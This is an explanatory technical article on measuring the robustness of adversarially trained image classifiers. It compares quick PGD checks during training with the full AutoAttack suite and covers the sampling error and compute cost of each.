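# Quick and full robustness evaluation in adversarial training

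## Why robustness can only be estimated by attacking the model

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input slightly, within a set limit, to raise the model's error on it, and the model then learns from the altered input. Most of the evidence on the method comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually measure robustness in two ways. They run a quick check, a short attack on a sample of images, every so often during training, and a full suite of much heavier and more varied attacks on the finished model. The quick check nearly always gives the higher figure. Nobody can compute the true robustness of a large network, so both figures are estimates, and both err on the high side.

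### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. Suppose a classifier $c$ correctly labels an image $x$ as $y$, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation, a list of numbers to add to the pixel values. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, $c(x+\delta)\neq y$, and $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$.

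The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Most work measures the change with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 means that each red, green or blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Budgets of this size are meant to leave the true class of the picture unchanged. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the task would make no sense with a budget of half the pixel range, because the attacker could turn every image into the same plain grey. They concede that real attackers need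 not respect such limits, but argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

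Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on one image. The outer minimization finds the weights that make the average of these losses as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two by attacking a batch of images, updating the weights on the attacked versions, and then moving to the next batch.

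The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss, as a function of $\delta$, has many separate peaks, and no practical algorithm for large networks is guaranteed to find the highest. Training therefore uses whatever perturbation the attack finds. As De Palma (2026) states in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the loss at this perturbation is at most the worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

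### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from some perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$ and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{(t)},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. This suits an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which limits each pixel value separately, so changing a value with a weak effect on the loss doesn't reduce how much a value with a strong effect can change.

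The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves at a time. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings the perturbation back inside the budget whenever a step has carried it out. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm this is plain clipping, and Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write it that way: anything above $\epsilon$ becomes $\epsilon$, and anything below $-\epsilon$ becomes $-\epsilon$. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is an odd name. It refers to descent on the negative of the loss.)

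Many versions of PGD start at a random point within the perturbation budget instead of at the original image. Some restart from several such points and count the attack as successful if any run fools the model. Different starts can lead to different local maxima of the loss. A random start also helps against gradient masking, where the model's gradients point the attack in the wrong direction.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7, which means PGD with seven steps, using a step size of 2 and a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the change to one pixel value starts at +3 and the gradient keeps pointing up. The change goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts to 8, and it stays there. A change that starts at −8 only reaches +6 in seven steps, so the attack can fall short of the far edge of the budget even when the gradient never changes direction. The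 fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs much less computation, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

PGD needs the model's gradients, and hence its weights. This makes it a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming such an attacker by default, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be the probabilities of all classes or just the winning label. Some attackers try random changes and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. Others build the adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target.

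The strength of a black-box attack depends heavily on the substitute model that supplies its gradients. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of test images correctly without an attack and 50.0% under PGD-7 with its own gradients. It got 64.2% right when PGD-7 used the gradients of an independent copy from the same kind of adversarial training. When the copy had learned only from ordinary images, the attack had almost no effect, and the model got 86.0% right. A white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has, so it ought to do at least as well. If the black-box attack does better, something is probably wrong with the model's gradients.

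### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier on $n$ images is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,c(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. An attack $A$ cannot test all perturbations. It returns one perturbation $\delta_A(x_i)$ for each image, and the measured figure is

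$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,c(x_i+\delta_A(x_i))=y_i\,\big]$$

An image that meets the first condition also meets the second, since $\delta_A(x_i)$ is one of the allowed perturbations. Hence $R \le R_A$ for every attack. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on the perturbed image. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed one. The difference $R_A - R$ is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it.

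The share of images that withstand an attack even though an adversarial example exists can be large. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 model with FGSM, PGD-7 and PGD-20, and measured accuracies of 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%. So at least 10.3% of the images withstood FGSM despite having an adversarial example, and at least 4.2% withstood PGD-7. The PGD-7 result alone would not have shown which images made up that 4.2%.

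Testing every possible perturbed image is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with a perturbation budget of 8, each can take up to 17 whole-number values, which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidate images. Random sampling is also inadequate because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

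A guided search like PGD does far better, but it can still miss a successful attack. It may stop too soon. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that a median of three steps was enough to fool an ImageNet network without defences, while some images need thousands. PGD can also get stuck. With a fixed step size, it often moves between the same few points on the edge of the budget, and once it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same moves forever. Doldo and colleagues stop a run early when they detect such a cycle, because that run will never succeed, though a run from another starting point still might.

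As *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) puts it, concluding that a model is robust because an attack failed confuses "failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier".

Something useful does follow from the inequality. Suppose that several attacks run on the same images and that an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. The images that survive attacks $A$ and $B$ together are those that survive $A$ and also survive $B$, so there cannot be more of them than survive $A$ alone. Adding an attack to a set can lower the figure or leave it where it was, and can never raise it. Each addition brings the estimate closer to the true value or does nothing. (All this assumes a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. For models with random components even the definition of robust accuracy changes.)

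Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, now the standard full suite for image classifiers, and applied it to a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group. Its four attacks individually reduced the model's accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they reduced it to 44.04%. The joint figure is lower than the best single one because the attacks break partly different images, and an image counts as broken if any one attack succeeds on it. Averaging the four accuracies would have given 46.7%, a weaker result than three of the attacks achieved alone.

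Replacing one attack with another carries no such guarantee. Mądry and colleagues also ran a 30-step attack with a different loss function on their CIFAR-10 model. The model's accuracy was 46.8%, one point higher than under PGD-20, which uses fewer steps. A full suite is therefore guaranteed to give an accuracy no higher than the quick check's only if it also counts the quick check's successful attacks. Otherwise, a lower accuracy is expected because the suite's attacks are stronger, but it is not guaranteed. The evaluation gap is the difference between the two accuracies for the same model and images.

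### Why exact verification does not replace attacks

Unlike an attack, a verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists for a given image. Complete verifiers decide every case, given enough time. In the worst case that time grows exponentially with network size, and De Palma reports that current tools fail to certify adversarially trained networks within a reasonable time. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they use a simplified outer bound on the network's possible outputs. However, they fail to certify many images that are in fact robust, so the certified share is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains.

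Even in the newest work, tighter bounds take longer to compute. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), semidefinite programming methods give some of the tightest bounds for $\ell_2$ budgets (limits on the overall length of the perturbation), but they still require too much computation for networks with more than about ten thousand neurons. Looser methods can handle networks with millions of neurons.

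A verified lower bound and an upper bound from an attack can together give a precise estimate of robust accuracy when both are tight. Croce and Hein cite a handwritten-digit classifier with a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack, a gap of 0.64 points. But its developers had trained it for certification, which generally lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and models trained this way still offer a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adversarially trained ones. For large networks trained with plain adversarial training, attacks remain the practical way to estimate robustness.

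### Training, validation and test points

Measured robust accuracy also depends on which images are used. Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. The model learns its weights from the training points. It doesn't learn from the validation points, which developers use to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to keep, among other things. Developers use the test points to measure the model once those decisions are final. If they choose a checkpoint by its score on the test points, that score will be somewhat too high, because they chose the checkpoint for scoring well on those same images.

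The rule that more attacks can only lower measured robust accuracy holds for a fixed set of images. A quick check on training images and a full suite on test images differ both in the strength of the attack and in whether the model was trained on the images. Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained models can keep improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. A high figure on training images may therefore be quite accurate for those images but not a reliable estimate for new ones.

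## The quick check during training

A quick check pauses adversarial training to measure the model's current robustness. It usually happens at the end of each epoch (one pass through all the training images). Training runs for tens or hundreds of epochs, and the results form a curve of robust accuracy over the run.

### One check, step by step

The training program first stops updating the weights. The attack still needs gradients, but it uses them to change pixel values. Because the weights stay fixed throughout the check, the result applies to a single model, which the developers can save as a checkpoint.

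The program then switches the network from training mode to evaluation mode. This matters mainly for batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard mean and spread. In training mode, the layer calculates the mean and spread from the current batch, so the output for one image depends partly on the rest of the batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both. In evaluation mode, it uses those stored averages, so an image gets the same output whatever else is in the batch. Without the switch, the check would measure a slightly different network from the one people will later use, and the attacked images would alter the stored averages.

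Next, the program loads a set of images, preferably the same ones at every check. It runs ten steps of PGD on each image from a random start and classifies the result with the network. An image that the network gets wrong without an attack also counts as not robust. The program records the robust accuracy under PGD-10, usually next to the accuracy on the unperturbed images, and switches the network back to training mode for the next epoch.

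Numerical precision can also affect the result. Many developers train in half precision (16 bits instead of 32) because it is faster. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, did so too but always measured robustness in single precision (32 bits), since half precision can make a model look more robust than it is. This happens because gradients are rounded. For example, a very small gradient entry may round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to move that pixel value.

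### Usual settings and real variants

For CIFAR-10, the usual settings are a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. These are also the defaults in torchattacks, a software library of attacks. Ten steps of this size can move a pixel value from one end of the allowed range to the other, while seven steps would be too few.

In one 110-epoch run from the training logs that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) released as *robust overfitting*, the program attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with these settings after every epoch, using one starting point per image. Training took about 277 seconds per epoch and the check about 52. The check took roughly a fifth as long, as expected, because training also used PGD-10 and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In total, the checks took about an hour and a half out of ten hours.

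Other developers use fewer images and a longer attack. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained with PGD-10 but checked with PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. This takes about 41,000 gradient computations per check, compared with 100,000 for PGD-10 on 10,000 images with the same network. Their check therefore used a stronger attack and less computation, but had a larger sampling error.

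In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) describe a far smaller check. At the end of an epoch, they ran five steps of PGD from one starting point on a single batch of 128 training images, which takes only 640 gradient computations. They did this to detect a sudden loss of all robustness, a known danger when the training attack has only one step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed the same approach and stopped training early based on PGD accuracy on training images. For their reported results, they used a much heavier attack on 1,000 random images, with 50 steps from each of ten starting points and a step size of a quarter of the budget. This takes 500 gradient computations per image, so it was not a quick check, despite the small number of images.

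Some programs run checks less often than every epoch. The robustness library logs results every five epochs by default, according to its *Training and evaluating networks via command line*. When it trains a model without adversarial training, it reports robust accuracy only if the user asks for it.

Researchers still use PGD-10. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, chose their checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on validation images and then tested them with AutoAttack. They describe PGD as a common choice for this purpose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, used PGD-10 to compare robust accuracy on training and test images, and called it a "standard and computationally stable choice". They used it for reported results and do not describe a check after every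 epoch, but they also used the short attack for a comparison and AutoAttack for their main claim about robustness.

### Why the training log is no substitute

Adversarial training can measure robust accuracy without running extra attacks. For every batch, the program attacks the images and runs the network on them, so it can count how many the network classifies correctly before it updates the weights. Averaging over all batches gives one figure per epoch.

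The logs in *robust overfitting* contain both figures for each epoch. In the run described above, the program attacked both sets of images with PGD-10, yet the two figures differ widely at the end:

| Epoch (counted from 0) | Average over training batches | Separate check on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| 40 | 45.3% | 46.9% |
| 64 | 56.3% | 52.6% |
| 109 | 63.9% | 48.1% |

Part of the reason is that the weights change between batches. With 128 images per batch, the program updates the weights about 390 times per epoch, so the average mixes results from about 390 different models and may not match the robustness of any of them. In the first epoch the model improves quickly, so the early batches pull the average far below the level the model has reached by the end. The average for the second epoch was 25.9%, close to the 26.4% the separate check had measured just before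 that epoch began.

The training images also differ from the originals because developers usually apply data augmentation, small random changes that give the model more variety to learn from. Gowal and colleagues, for example, added a four-pixel border around each image, cropped a random section of the original size, and flipped some images from left to right. Cropping can remove the edge of an object and make it harder to recognise, which tends to lower the logged accuracy. Because the changes are random, the images also vary somewhat from one epoch to the next.

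The network may even be in a different mode. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that Rice and colleagues generated their training attacks with batch normalisation in training mode, whereas TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, generates them in evaluation mode. The two programs also use different starting perturbations and different amounts of weight decay. Such differences can change robust accuracy by 5 percentage points.

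By the end of the run, the logged figure overestimated robustness on test images by 16 points. Weight changes and augmentation cannot explain this gap, since both tend to lower the logged figure. The model had become much better at resisting attacks on its training images, while its robustness on test images had fallen from its peak.

The logged figure can also mislead because the model is learning to resist the attack that produces it. In an experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion with single-step training, accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% just as accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. They measured both on test images, so the choice of attack alone made the FGSM figure misleading. A separate check that repeats the training attack has the same problem. The check used by Gowal and colleagues at least had more steps than their training attack, 40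 rather than 10. On ImageNet, Luo and colleagues trained with only two PGD steps, so a log from those batches would measure resistance to an attack much weaker than PGD-10.

The TRADES training attack perturbs an image to make the network's output as different as possible from its output for the original. It does not use the correct label, so it is not directly optimized to cause a wrong answer. In an unstable run, Li and colleagues found epochs in which the model classified more training images correctly with this attack than without it. True robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, because the unperturbed image is itself within the perturbation budget. If a training log shows higher accuracy with the attack than without it, the logged robust accuracy is therefore too high.

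Developers can still check robustness on training images. They can choose a fixed set, leave out the augmentation, and run the procedure described above after the epoch ends. The result then measures the robustness of a single model, but only on images it was trained on.

### The sampling error of one check

A check on a few hundred or thousand images is also a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. Suppose the attack fails on a share $p$ of all images of the relevant kind, and the developers draw $n$ of them at random. Each image counts as 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$. The measured robust accuracy is the average of $n$ such values, so its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

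$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points for 256 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. About 95% of samples give a robust accuracy within two standard errors of the true value, so a model with 50% robust accuracy under PGD-10 could easily score 45% or 55% in a check on 256 images. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images. At a robust accuracy of 30% or 70%, the standard error is only about 8% smaller than at 50%.

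When the check covers all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the result has no sampling error for those images. The 0.5 points then describe only how well the result carries over to new images of the same kind.

Averaging over several training runs does not remove the error from the choice of test images if all the models are tested on the same ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five models with PGD-10 and reported an average robust accuracy of 50.48% on 1,000 images, with a spread of 0.20 points. That spread measures the variation between training runs. The choice of images adds an uncertainty of about 1.6 points, which averaging does not reduce because a sample that is easier than average would be easier for all five models.

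Testing on more images also doesn't correct the overestimate from a weak attack. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry's group, a larger test set would have made the robust accuracy measured with PGD-7 more precise, but it would still have been at least 4 points too high.

Developers with limited computing time must therefore choose between more images and more steps. With the computing time they used for their PGD-40 check on 1,024 images, Gowal and colleagues could have run PGD-10 on 4,096 images, which would have cut the standard error from 1.6 to 0.8 points. The longer attack is the better choice if developers suspect PGD-10 misses many adversarial examples. If it misses about equally many for every checkpoint, these misses cancel out when they compare checkpoints, and the extra images are more useful. But they cannot tell from PGD-10 alone whether it does.

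### Comparing two checkpoints on the same images

During training, the exact robust accuracy often matters less than whether one checkpoint is better than another. If each checkpoint were tested on its own random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points at 50% robust accuracy. This is larger than the standard error of a single check because both measurements contain random error.

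Testing both on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Two checkpoints from nearby epochs have similar weights and usually succeed and fail on mostly the same images. An image that both classify correctly under attack adds equally to both figures, and an image that both get wrong adds to neither. Only the images on which they differ affect the comparison. Let $b$ be the share of images on which only the earlier checkpoint withstands the attack, and $c$ the share on which only the later one does. The difference in robust accuracy is $c-b$, with a standard error of

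$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the later checkpoint gains 6% of the images and loses 4%, for a net improvement of 2 points. With 1,000 images, the standard error of this difference is 1.0 point, compared with 2.2 points for separate samples. Separate samples would need about five times as many images per checkpoint to reach the same precision.

| Images per check | Standard error of one check | Of a difference, separate images | Of a difference, same images |
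|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

(All errors are in percentage points, for a robust accuracy near 50%. The last column uses the example of 6% gained and 4% lost.)

Testing both models on the same images helps less as the models differ on more of them. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on half of the images, and sharing the images would not help. The random starting perturbations also add a little noise, which the developers can reduce by using the same ones at every check.

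Even a precise comparison applies only to the two moments when the checks ran. In the run from *robust overfitting*, robust accuracy on the test images rose from 44.7% to 46.9% between epochs 43 and 44. Sampling error cannot explain a 2.2-point difference on 10,000 images, so the model must have changed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was still high then. After the program cut it to a tenth, consecutive checks over the next ten epochs differed by less than one point.

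### What developers use the check for

How precise a check must be depends on the decision. A collapse is the easiest thing to detect. If the model of Wong and colleagues still had a robust accuracy of 40%, the chance that it would fail on all 128 images would be $0.6^{128}$, or less than one in $10^{28}$. A standard error of more than four points is harmless when developers are looking for a fall from 40% to zero. Using training images also matters little, since a collapsed model loses its robustness on them too.

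Choosing when to stop, or which checkpoint to keep, takes more precision. Gowal and colleagues kept the weights that had the highest PGD-40 accuracy on the validation images. In the *robust overfitting* run, the best result on the test images was 52.6%, at epoch 64, and the final one was 48.1%. A check on 1,000 images would probably have revealed a decline this large. It could not have distinguished epoch 64 from epochs 63 and 67, but those scored within 0.02 points of it on the full test set, so the choice among the three matters little.

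Tuning is the most demanding use of the quick check, because the differences between reasonable settings are often small. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 models to compare losses, network sizes and other choices. Ordinary adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 50.8% and TRADES gave 51.9%, a difference small enough that a single check on 1,024 images could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Chance differences between runs were even smaller, with a spread of only 0.23 points across ten runs with identical settings. For each setting, the researchers trained two models and kept the one that did better in the quick check. With so few images, the check could identify a run that had gone badly, but it could not reliably pick the better of two normal runs. To compare settings, they used a much heavier set of attacks on all the test images.

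## The full attack suite and what it costs

A quick check is good enough for following a training run, but developers need stronger attacks to measure the robust accuracy they publish. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues note in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) that AutoAttack is still the usual choice for CIFAR classifiers without random components. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack. Its creators, Croce and Hein, also fixed all the settings, such as the number of steps, so that nobody has to tune the attacks for a new model. They saw poor tuning as a common reason published robustness figures were too high.

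### APGD-CE: PGD with an automatic step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. A large step crosses the perturbation budget quickly but can keep jumping over the peaks of the loss, while a small step climbs more precisely but may settle on a low peak near the starting point. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and moves to smaller ones. Its first step size is $2\epsilon$, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

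In AutoAttack, each APGD run has 100 steps. The algorithm reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

For example, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 15 of the 19 steps between the reviews at 22 and 41 raise the loss. The second condition catches cycles like those that Doldo and colleagues observed in ordinary PGD. A run could climb for three steps, fall back on the fourth, and repeat this forever. Exactly 75% of its steps would raise the loss, but it would never exceed its previous highest loss.

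After halving the step size, APGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The early checks on whether to halve it are far apart, which leaves time to explore with large steps. Each update also combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement, so the direction changes less abruptly.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD: three fixed step sizes, each with and without this carried-over movement. All the attacks used the same number of steps and restarts. With the usual cross-entropy loss (the "CE" in APGD-CE), APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six versions on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where PGD did best with a fixed step of $2\epsilon$. Steps that large make PGD behave more like a random search, which depends less on accurate gradients.

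### APGD-T: nine target classes and a different loss

The cross-entropy loss has a weakness that a better step size cannot fix. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_i$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose the four highest logits are 10, 8, 5 and 3, and the correct class has the 10. Its probability is about 87%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's decision on any image, but in single precision the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the others round to 0. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack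 has no direction to follow, even though the model is no more robust than before.

APGD-T replaces cross-entropy with the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or targeted DLR:

$$L_{\text{DLR}}(x,y,t) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

Here $t$ is the wrong class the attack targets, and $z_{\pi_1}$, $z_{\pi_3}$ and $z_{\pi_4}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. If the target is the class with the logit of 8, the loss is $-(10-8)/(10-4)$, or $-1/3$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels. The loss becomes positive only when the target class has a higher logit than the correct one.

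The denominator averages two logits because, with the third-highest alone, the loss would always be −1 when the correct class ranked first and the target third. A constant loss has zero gradient, so the attack could not make progress.

APGD-T runs 100 steps for each of nine target classes, which are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the attack targets all of them. Croce and Hein compared APGD-T with an untargeted version, which accepts any wrong class, on 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35. It also used more computing time, with nine runs per image instead of five, so the choice of targets may not explain the whole difference.

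### FAB-T and Square Attack

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's decision. The attack succeeds if that change is within $\epsilon$. PGD and APGD instead look for the highest loss within a given budget.

To find it, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the estimated distance to the boundary is

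$$d = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\|_1}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient entries over all pixel values. It is the fastest rate at which the correct class's lead can shrink when every pixel value may change by the same amount. If the lead is 2 and the denominator is 100, the estimate is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. The real boundary is curved, so FAB moves to the estimated point, recalculates the gradient and repeats, while pulling the search back towards the original image. Once it finds a misclassified image, it tries points between that image and the original to make the change smaller.

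FAB-T, the version in AutoAttack, does this for 100 steps with each of nine target classes. An untargeted version would need the gradients of all the class scores at every step, which takes too much time and memory on a dataset with a thousand classes, like ImageNet.

Square Attack uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, so it still works when the gradients are zero or misleading. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image, runs the model, and keeps the change if it increases the loss. The squares start large and become smaller. AutoAttack limits the search to 5,000 tries per image.

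### How the four results become one

AutoAttack first removes the images that the model gets wrong without an attack. It then passes each attack only the images that have withstood all the earlier ones. In this invented example with ten images, the model misclassifies image 1 from the start:

| Stage | Images it would break if run on images 2–10 | Images it receives | Images it breaks | Robust accuracy so far |
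|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 1–10 | 1 | 90% |
| APGD-CE | 2, 3, 4 | 2–10 | 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| APGD-T | 2, 3, 5 | 5–10 | 5 | 50% |
| FAB-T | 2, 3, 5 | 6–10 | none | 50% |
| Square Attack | 2, 6 | 6–10 | 6 | 40% |

On its own, each of the four attacks would leave a robust accuracy of 60% or 70%. Together they leave 40%, because different attacks succeed on different images. The cascade takes 25 runs, while running all four attacks on all nine remaining images would take 36 and give the same result.

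The order of the attacks affects how much compute the suite uses but not the final accuracy, apart from small differences due to random starts. It also affects how useful each attack seems. FAB-T breaks three images when it runs alone, but here it adds nothing because APGD-CE and APGD-T have already broken all three.

### What each attack adds and how long it takes

In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each stage contributes. They attacked four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 test images, running the attacks on one RTX A6000 graphics processor. Three models had ordinary adversarial training: a WideResNet-28-10 and a smaller PreActResNet-18, both trained with extra images from a generative model, and an XCiT-L12 vision transformer. The fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking.

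With a budget of 8/255, the share of images on which the attacks succeeded rose as follows:

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + FAB-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

These rates appear to include images that the models misclassified without an attack. For the WideResNet, a success rate of 32.2% means a robust accuracy of 67.8%, close to the 67.31% that Croce and colleagues list for the same model on RobustBench. The other two adversarially trained models are also within about half a point of their listed values, a difference well within the sampling error for 1,000 images.

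The next table shows the average number of queries per image and the total time for all 1,000 images. A query is one forward or one backward pass through the network.

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 196; 74 s | 186; 20 s | 195; 213 s | 142; 22 s |
| + APGD-T | 1,440; 556 s | 1,260; 139 s | 1,262; 1,392 s | 629; 193 s |
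| + FAB-T | 3,290; 1,258 s | 2,859; 308 s | 2,848; 3,110 s | 1,267; 359 s |
| + Square Attack | 6,683; 2,449 s | 5,792; 548 s | 5,755; 6,046 s | 1,818; 672 s |

On the WideResNet, the full suite took 33 times as long as APGD-CE alone. Running time also depends on the type of network. The XCiT-L12 needed almost the same number of queries as the PreActResNet-18 but took 11 times as long because each pass through it is slower.

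Melis and colleagues also ran attacks with and without random starting points. Separately, they tested averaging gradients over random transformations of the image, a technique meant for defences that use randomness. On the three adversarially trained models, each change usually moved the success rate by no more than about 0.1 points.

### Why robust models take longer to test

On the WideResNet, an image that withstands the full suite takes roughly 9,700 queries: about 200 for APGD-CE, 1,800 for APGD-T, 2,700 for FAB-T and 5,000 for Square Attack. The FAB-T figure is an estimate, calculated by dividing its average query count by the share of images that reached it. An image that APGD-CE breaks takes only about 200 queries, because the later attacks are not run on it.

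About 68% of the images withstood all four attacks on this model, and they account for nearly all the queries. If only 30% had withstood them and APGD-CE had broken the rest, the average would have been about 3,000 queries instead of 6,683. The sparse ResNet-18, the least robust of the four models, needed only 1,818. Testing therefore takes more queries when adversarial training makes a model more robust.

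### The cost of running the suite after every epoch

Suppose developers wanted to test the WideResNet on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after each of 200 epochs. Multiplying the times measured by Melis and colleagues by 10 for the images and by 200 for the epochs gives these figures:

| Evaluation | One check on 10,000 images | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 (estimate) | 79 seconds | 4.4 hours |
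| APGD-CE | 12 minutes | 41 hours |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 1.5 hours | 13 days |
| Full AutoAttack | 6.8 hours | 57 days |

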